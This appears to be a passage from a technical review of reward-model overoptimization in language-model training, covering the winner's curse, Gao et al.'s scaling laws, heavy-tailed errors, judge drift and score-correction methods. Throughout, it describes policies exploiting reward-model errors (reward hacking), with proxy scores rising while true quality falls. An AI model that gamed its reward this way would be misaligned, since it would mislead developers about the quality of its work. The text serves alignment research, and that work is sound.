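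The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. A simulation mistake led the original paper to overstate how quickly it shrinks. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an expected disappointment of 0.54, instead of the published 0.22, when each option is truly better than the next by one standard deviation of the error. The best option is chosen 73% of the time in that case. With gaps of three standard deviations, it is chosen 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

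Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one toward the value expected beforehand. In the best-of-16 example, this halves every score. The winner's adjusted score then averages 1.25, which matches its expected quality. But the same answer still wins, so the adjustment removes the disappointment without improving the choice. It can change the choice only if some scores need a larger correction than others.

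The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate if it has to pass a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language-model systems that try out changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. Suppose a change actually lowers performance by 1, and its measured effect has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. If developers accept the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53 on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of 0.53. Reinforcement learning resembles this case because it makes answers more likely when they score above expectation. The paper also derives the slope from the regression formula and identifies it with heritability in the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage passes to their offspring.

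Selecting for high scores can enlarge measurement error even when the model is well calibrated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that use a fitted model both to choose actions and to estimate their benefit. Researchers often defend these estimates by citing the model's accuracy, stability or calibration, or by evaluating the chosen actions with a second model fitted to held-out data. The paper finds that none of these defenses is sufficient, even with data from a randomized trial. A reward model's low expected calibration error on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the scores of selected answers are accurate.

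### The scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In the examples so far, selection enlarges the error, but true quality still improves. In experiments on language models, selection can also make true quality fall. To measure this cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as true quality. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project.

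The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and only one experiment used a KL penalty.

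As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, with the initial gold score set to zero. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position of its peak.

| Method | Fitted law | Peak at | Gold score at the peak | Back to zero at |
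|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | R = d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | R = d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

For each method, the coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. According to the fitted laws, best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the KL distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its own peak.

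Gao and colleagues chose the formulas empirically, by trying several forms. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and β fell as the models grew. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much fresh data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

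Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Some changes to a policy add to the KL distance without affecting either score, so a given KL distance represents different amounts of optimization for the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

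The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance but did not change the gold score at that distance. It only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much like stopping training sooner. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. The finding concerns a penalty on distance, not one on the estimated error of a score.

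The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. Real raters make mistakes and may prefer answers that only look good, and the experiment leaves out the gap this creates between labels and intentions. The gold and proxy models were both GPT-3 models, so they may have had more in common than a reward model has with people.

### Errors outside the training range

Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Under the regression formula, average quality rises linearly with the score. More noise reduces the slope but never makes it zero or negative. Even if the error variance were 100 times the variance of quality, the slope would be 1/101. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or there was some other kind of error.

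"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones. On this reading, ordinary noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, while errors on unfamiliar answers produce most of the β term. β is smaller for larger reward models, which would then mean that they score unfamiliar answers more reliably.

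A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how rare answers can make true quality rise and then fall as selection for high scores gets stronger. A policy gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two come up 49% of the time each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks useful on ordinary samples.

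This ranking alone determines the result of best-of-n. A single draw averages 0.74 in quality. Best-of-4 raises the average to 0.84, because four draws usually include the best answer and rarely include the worst. Best-of-16 lowers it to 0.76 and best-of-64 to 0.54, since 64 draws include the worst answer 73% of the time. The reward model is the same in every case, and a test on 50 random answers would contain only about one example of its mistake.

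### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors unrelated to quality can cause quality to fall if their distribution has a heavy tail. In such a distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns. When quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a good answer with a moderate error in its favor, but when only the error is heavy-tailed, it almost always comes from an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

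*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when someone keeps only answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the remaining answers eventually returns to the average of all answers. If the error is independent of quality, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range, from "benign" cases, where quality has the heavier tail and optimization stays useful, to "strong" cases, where further optimization does harm.

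A KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x, so the reference policy produces an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand tries raises its average score by more than 1, yet its KL distance is only about 0.013. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a KL distance of about 500. With heavy tails, the KL distance needed for the same gain in score shrinks toward zero as the errors become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL distance but are no better in true quality than the reference policy. They do not claim that training would necessarily find such policies.

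Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. The policy in the example makes extreme answers a million times as likely, so best-of-n would need at least a million draws to match it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, for which the winning score grows at most like a power of log n. That limit rules out the severe failures that are possible with a KL penalty.

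Kwa and colleagues found reassuring but indirect evidence that real reward models do not have heavy-tailed errors. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some of them random strings and some written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would require a KL distance of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The evidence is indirect because they measured the tails of the scores rather than of the errors. A stronger search might also find worse cases.

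Heavy tails also cannot fully explain the fitted laws, which eventually go below zero. As long as the error is independent of quality, a better answer always has a better chance of a high score, whatever the shape of the error. Selecting for high scores can therefore bring quality back down to its starting level but never below it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in those experiments depended on quality.

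Such a dependence can be subtle. In an example adapted from theirs, quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores an answer without error if its quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. To all other scores it adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Answers that score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are near-average answers with large positive errors. Stricter selection gives worse answers here even though the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors have light tails.

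### What newer experiments confirm and revise

The rise and fall has reappeared with newer models. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that under PPO with an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose slowly and then declined while the proxy score kept climbing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The researchers trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points, which implies a final gold score of about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

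*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three patterns besides a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. Which one occurs depends on how the error relates to the answers that optimization favors. Two of these patterns appeared in the 2025 experiments. In best-of-n with the small Gemma-2B model, the gold score of the ordinary reward model fell as the KL distance grew, and under PPO a modified reward model gave steady improvement throughout training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the curve of true quality has at most one turning point for best-of-n and a related method. Where those conditions hold, a developer who sees true quality start to fall need not expect it to recover with larger n.

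Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the qualities of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and derive two limits. A policy at KL distance K cannot improve average quality by more than σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data contain no information about the quality of any others. Combining the two limits gives

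improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify increasing the KL distance by only about 2.3. The bound shows where improvement has to stop, but it does not predict how far quality falls afterwards.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy reached rose in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Only the larger proxies showed a clear advantage for √(log M) over log M. The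 pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons, because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. They also only selected from or reweighted fixed sets of answers, and have yet to test the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

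Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write their verdicts as text. Larger ones again led to better policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. But accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model worked in training. Models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed test sets than models that answered directly, yet they usually produced worse policies. For some reward models, a version saved partway through training also worked better than the finished one.

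## Drift: when the answers or the judge change

Drift can happen because training moves the policy toward answers unlike those whose scores people have checked, or because a developer updates or replaces the reward model. These two causes need different checks. Suppose a policy's average score rises from 2.0 to 2.6 in a week. If the reward model stayed the same, the policy has changed, but its answers may be better or worse. If an engineer installed a new reward model that week, the policy may be writing exactly what it wrote before.

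### A frozen scorer and a moving policy

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested for the effect of a changing policy without collecting new human labels. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with both. The two scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to give higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust to this divergence than small ones.

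The gap between the two scores measures only the error that the reward models don't share. Suppose training raises an answer's score by 3 points, of which 1 point is real quality, 1.5 points are an error that both reward models make, and 0.5 points are an error made only by the one used in training. The second reward model's score then rises by 2.5 points, and the gap is 0.5. Overoptimization may therefore have begun well before 150,000 samples. The researchers warned that the two reward models might fail in the same way, and one of their examples suggests how. When the question was how US presidential elections work, the reward models strongly preferred a detailed, well-written but subtly wrong answer to one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written the wrong answer by hand, and the training data contained only answers from language models.

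Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The policy improved, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the gap arose because the scores came from single replies added to old conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. A fair check therefore needs scores and human judgments of the same answers.

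Accuracy can also fall on familiar kinds of answers. A later reward model, trained on all the data, picked the preferred answer 74% of the time among answers from the earliest policies, 70% among answers chosen by best-of-n, and 67% among answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its training data included all three kinds. The researchers attribute the decline to better answers being harder to tell apart.

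For harmlessness, the policy's scores did rise to the upper tail of those in the comparison data, and many early policies answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy. The crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request.

### How accuracy and calibration fall

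In a Scale AI study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a small reward model trained on English on summaries. They translated the texts to be summarized (the prompts), the summaries (the answers), or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results.

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
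|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers did far more damage than unfamiliar prompts, which matters because optimization changes the answers.

The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced increasing numbers of random words. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence collapsed too, and the calibration error dropped below its value for untouched text. The more dangerous errors therefore occur on answers that differ only slightly from familiar ones, and a policy that changes in small steps produces those answers first.

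These figures are a rough guide at best. They come from one reward model, and the researchers do not consider random word changes representative of any real shift. Training also tends to find answers that score too high, which translation does not, so the damage could be greater under optimization.

LeVine and colleagues proposed a warning signal that needs no labels, −log(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. High values are supposed to mean that the pair is unfamiliar. The signal was higher for a pair with translated answers than for an English pair about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It would probably work badly on an optimized policy, because it rises as scores fall. Answers that the policy learned to give because the reward model overrates them would look especially familiar. The signal also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's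 scores.

### Frozen scorers in recent training runs

Some frozen scorers stay reliable while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a scorer that their own company, FuturixAI, built from a 27-billion-parameter language model. The scorer gives the probability that the final answer to a math problem is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, then froze it and used it as the reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. They also checked all 25,600 answers the policy produced during training against an answer key.

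The scorer's expected calibration error on these answers was 7.4%. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. Accuracy on a separate math test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when the reward came from the answer key.

In a second run, they trained only on problems that the original policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The scorer was overconfident on these problems, giving an average score of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. It still scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 89% of the time. The policy improved and ended at 74.1% on the math test, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. That difference could be due to chance.

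The researchers blame the difficulty of the problems, and Bayes' rule shows how large that effect can be. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. If the distributions of scores for correct and incorrect answers stay the same, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct are multiplied by (17/83) / (36/64), or about 0.36. An answer that scores 50% then has only a 27% chance of being correct. This drift comes from the choice of prompts and would occur even if the policy never changed. The share of incorrect answers that scored above 50% stayed at 9–10% throughout the run, so the policy does not seem to have made the drift worse.

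Results also depend on how developers turn a frozen score into a reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to solve math problems with a frozen critic as its only reward and no KL penalty. A critic is the second network that PPO trains to estimate the expected score. When two answers to the same problem were both right or both wrong, the critic tended to score the longer one lower. A policy rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. With a correction for length, the policy at first overtook one trained on true verdicts but then lost its gain. When the researchers reduced the corrected score to pass or fail, three runs of 310 to 378 steps matched training on true verdicts.

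The pass-or-fail reward worked better because the policy got no extra reward for pushing a score further above the threshold. The test was also favorable because the critic came from a point 100 steps later in the original training run than the policy did. It had therefore already learned from answers like those the policy would write next.

### When a new judge replaces the old one

Zhang and Yang studied what happens when engineers replace a language-model judge with its successor. They describe a judge with the formula

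score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of an answer on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into the reported score. A new version can change any of the last three:

- **Origin.** If only b changes, all scores move in the same direction and the order stays the same.
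- **Order.** If w changes, some answers trade places. Suppose one proposal rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another rates 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first wins by 6.8 to 6.2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it loses by 5.6 to 7.4.
- **Resolution.** If g flattens, nearly all answers get the same score.

To see which of these happens in practice, the researchers had the old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine learning research proposals. In the table, agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The repeat scoring column shows how well each version agreed with itself when it scored the proposals twice.

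| Replacement | Average shift, in standard deviations | Agreement of old and new | Agreement on repeat scoring | Top 30% replaced | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% | 86% |

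The new version of Mistral could no longer distinguish between most proposals, and gave 93% of them the same score. Of the proposals in the old version's top 30%, 59% dropped out. Picking 30% at random would have replaced 70% on average, so the new selection overlapped with the old one only somewhat more than a random selection would have. But even the old version replaced 38% of its own selection when it scored the proposals again. In a separate analysis that subtracted this kind of noise, changing versions added about 14 percentage points of turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

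The new Mistral's fault was in its final score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and its defect counts separated good proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's had. Changing the randomness of its output made no difference, but rewording the instruction restored part of the spread in scores. On a set of code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. The prompt is therefore part of the instrument, and engineers need to test the combination of model and prompt they will use.

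Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed a lot, though its average does not show this. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A judge that changes an old ranking can still be the better instrument. The new version's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, the highest of the six judges, while the others ranged from 0.29 to 0.35.

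Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small anchor set before using it to score anything important. Their set had 48 proposals, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The test takes about 200 calls to the judges.

| Fault | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed proposals differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
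| Order | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Calibrate, by fitting a curve from old scores to new ones |

Qwen comes closest to a pure change of origin, but it also fails the check on order, since 0.61 is below both 0.70 and 0.68. A straight-line correction fitted to all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved. Calibration alone therefore could not have corrected for any of the three replacements.

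The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two more pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on a larger set. Calibration cut the share of changed accept-or-reject decisions from 33% to 19%, but it could not change which proposals made the top 30%, because an increasing curve preserves their ranking. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, so a newer or stronger judge will often not be stricter.

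These judges were language models, but the same three faults in a reward model would have different effects on a policy. Shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount changes nothing in best-of-n or GRPO, while a change in the ranking of those answers changes what the policy learns. If the reward model loses resolution, the differences between scores are mostly noise, and GRPO usually enlarges them.

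### Monitoring a judge with fixed anchors

Companies that use a judge over the internet may not know when it changes. If their product's average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set of 200 answers that people have already rated. After every five new answers, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human ratings stay fixed, so a lasting change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings can come only from the judge.

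To decide when the gap has changed, Li uses a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become stricter than it was at the start. If g is the latest gap between judge and human, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and q is the original judge's average gap, each rescoring multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the judge has not changed, g averages q and the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below q and the wealth grows. With λ = 1 and a steady difference of 0.05, it would pass 100 after 95 rescorings.

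A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. One of the two datasets has five rated qualities, such as correctness and coherence, so it needs ten gamblers, two for each quality. An alarm goes off when any gambler's money reaches 100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. A common alternative is to repeat a standard significance test at the 5% level after every rescoring. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over hundreds of tests.

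A separate monitor watches for falling scores on the new answers. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product has changed. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows within a set number of answers, the verdict is that the judge has changed. Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR), using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers per condition. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some streams, a real successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced it after 300 answers. In others, the same judge received a stricter instruction.

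| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms without any change, anchor monitor | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms without any change, repeated significance test | 75% | 67% |
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instruction correctly attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The last row uses a waiting period of 300 answers, and in half of those streams the product had also become worse. The streams reuse the same scored answers, so the counts measure only how reliably the monitor catches these two changes. The new version was more lenient and could not have triggered the monitor for falling scores, so only the stricter instruction tests whether the method can tell a changed judge from a worse product.

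The anchor monitor has to detect a change in the judge in time. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 answers, it detected the new version in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. In a test with a large artificial shift in the judge's scores and a shorter waiting period, the same sparse anchors led to the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 streams on HelpSteer2, because the other monitor reacted long before the anchor monitor did. If the judge and the product change together, the verdict identifies only the change in the judge, so engineers have to recheck the product afterwards. The anchor monitor is also slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, and human ratings go out of date if the standard for a good answer changes.

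### What fixed anchors cannot detect

Li proves that a change in the product cannot affect the anchors' scores. This makes the verdict trustworthy, but it also means that anchors cannot show when a frozen reward model has become wrong about a policy's new answers. A frozen reward model gives the anchors the same scores every time, so the anchor alarm has no change to detect. The other monitor does not help either, because it treats the judge's scores as correct and checks whether they fall, while overoptimization makes them rise.

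The invented reward model gives half a point too much per hundred words. Suppose its anchors are 40 to 150 words long and the policy now writes 450-word answers. Rescoring the anchors shows no change, but people prefer the new answers to the earlier 150-word ones 45% of the time, when the scores predict 79%. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the observed rate is about 5 percentage points, so the 34-point gap would be easy to detect. Detecting a smaller error takes more comparisons, about 350 to distinguish a true rate of 68% from a predicted 73% by two standard errors.

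Without such labels, developers can still look for indirect signs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among scorers, and answers with unusually high scores but weak independent support. These signs can help developers decide which answers to label first, but they cannot replace the labels, because scores also rise when a policy really improves, and scorers that share an error will agree.

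The labeled answers have to come from the current policy, after any selection the developers apply. If they use best-of-64, people should judge the winning answers rather than a random sample. Further training can change the policy's answers and make the result obsolete, so a fixed test set cannot be used to confirm that a corrected score is still accurate. Developers can also use the new labels to retrain the reward model, but this changes how it scores answers, so the new version needs its own check against the anchors.

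## Correcting the score before the policy uses it

When a reward model's scores disagree with human judgments, developers can correct the scores instead of retraining the model. A correction formula with one or two fitted constants needs far fewer labels than retraining, but some corrections have no effect on the policy.

### Which rescalings matter

Applying an increasing formula to the scores does not change which answer best-of-n picks. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more sensitive, because its exact solution weights each answer by e^(score/τ). Adding b to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights by e^(b/τ), and this factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. Multiplying every score by c turns e^(score/τ) into e^(c × score/τ), which is the same as keeping the scores and dividing τ by c.

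| Correction | Best-of-n | Training with a KL penalty | GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all scores for a prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all scores by c | No effect | Same as dividing τ by c | No effect |
| Apply an increasing curve | No effect | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| Use another feature, such as length | Can change the choice | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |

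Multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing the KL penalty weight τ. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty affects only how far along the gold-score curve a policy travels. If that holds generally, shrinking the scores of an overconfident reward model makes the policy stop earlier on the curve but does not raise the curve's peak.

Training code can also change the scale unintentionally. Many PPO implementations divide scores by the standard deviation of the current batch. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this multiplies the effective τ by that standard deviation. If the spread of scores falls from 2 to 1 as the policy's answers become more alike, the effective penalty halves during training.

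### Bending the scale

A curved formula can change which policy training favors, because training maximizes the average score. Suppose one policy always gives answers that score 2, while another gives answers that score 0 half the time and 5 the other half. The second has the higher average, 2.5. The sigmoid function turns scores of 0, 2 and 5 into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99, so the averages become 0.88 for the first policy and 0.75 for the second, and training now favors the first.

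A curve with an upper limit also reduces the effect of enormous errors. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised its average score by more than 1 because one answer in a thousand had an error above 1,000. If every score must fall between 0 and 1, those answers can add at most 0.001 to the average. The limit also shrinks real differences between the scores of very good answers. The pass-or-fail reward that worked best in *Unlocking the Critic* is an extreme case, since it gives every passing answer the same score.

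With an ordinary reward model, however, a nonlinear transformation makes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores matter. The sigmoid turns scores of 0 and 2 into values 0.38 apart. If the reward model adds 5 to every score for that prompt, the same two answers end up only 0.006 apart, and the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. Developers can avoid this by first subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid then gives the reward model's implied probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

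### A probability as the reward

The scorer that Agnihotri and Kapoor tested in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* does not have this problem, because its output is a probability from the start. It is a language model with a specially trained output layer. It receives a math problem, an answer, and the question of whether the final answer is correct, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the options. It writes no text. The output layer gives each option a probability in a single pass. The researchers ask the question twice, with the options in both orders, and average the results, because language models tend to favor an option for its position. They then convert the averaged probability p into a reward:

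reward = sigmoid(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556).

The two constants come from the 1,024 labeled answers used for calibration. Since 1.036 is close to 1, the formula mainly multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by e^(−0.556), or 0.57. A probability of 50% becomes 36%, and 90% becomes 85%. The formula cannot change which of two answers scores higher, but averaging over the two option orders can, because it adds a second reading.

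During training, this reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained a second policy with an ordinary judge, the language model from which they had built the scorer. They took the judge's probabilities from its next-word predictions and applied the same averaging and calibration. This judge's average reward was 9 to 13 points too low, and its expected calibration error was 14.1%, about twice the scorer's.

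The better reward did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on the math test reached 76.8% with the scorer and 75.5% with the ordinary judge, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.5 to 3.1 points, includes zero. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, barely more than the untrained policy, so training alone does not explain the improvement.

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the weak link to how GRPO learns. It compares eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately could help only in the remaining 43%. Even there the advantage was moderate. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the scorer ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. The comparison also cancels out any underestimate common to all eight answers.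 GRPO therefore cannot use part of the improvement in calibration.

The experiment also does not show how much the formula contributed, because no policy was trained on the scorer's uncorrected probabilities. There was only one training run per reward.

The two constants fitted on math also lowered the scorer's calibration error in all four other domains tested, but on code the error fell only from 16.2% to 14.2%. Of the code answers that the uncorrected scorer rated above 90%, only 74% were right. Refitting the constants on 100 labeled code answers lowered the error to 9.0%. For the ordinary judge, constants fitted on math made calibration worse in all four domains. A correction fitted for one instrument and domain may therefore fail on another, so developers need some labels from each new domain to check it.

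On problems that the original policy mostly failed, the researchers also asked the scorer which step contained the first error. They gave a failed answer up to half a point, depending on how much of the solution came before that step. Adding this partial credit to true verdicts from an answer key gave 75.7% on the math test, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial credit is appealing because 42–51% of the groups contained no correct answer, so GRPO could have learned nothing from those groups with the answer key alone.

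### Lowering overestimates of partial solutions

To reduce the overestimates that process reward models tend to give, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the score of a partial solution, q₁ the success rate of the language model that generated the training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the model that will actually finish the solution. Then

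r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first part is ordinary prediction error. The second comes from the difference between the two language models and is positive whenever the labels came from the stronger one.

The correction uses several scoring layers on top of one shared language model. A small network, trained on held-out data, first estimates a weight for each layer on each partial solution. The method then multiplies each weight by e^(−score/κ), where κ is a constant, so that layers with lower scores count for more. The final score is the weighted average of the layers' scores.

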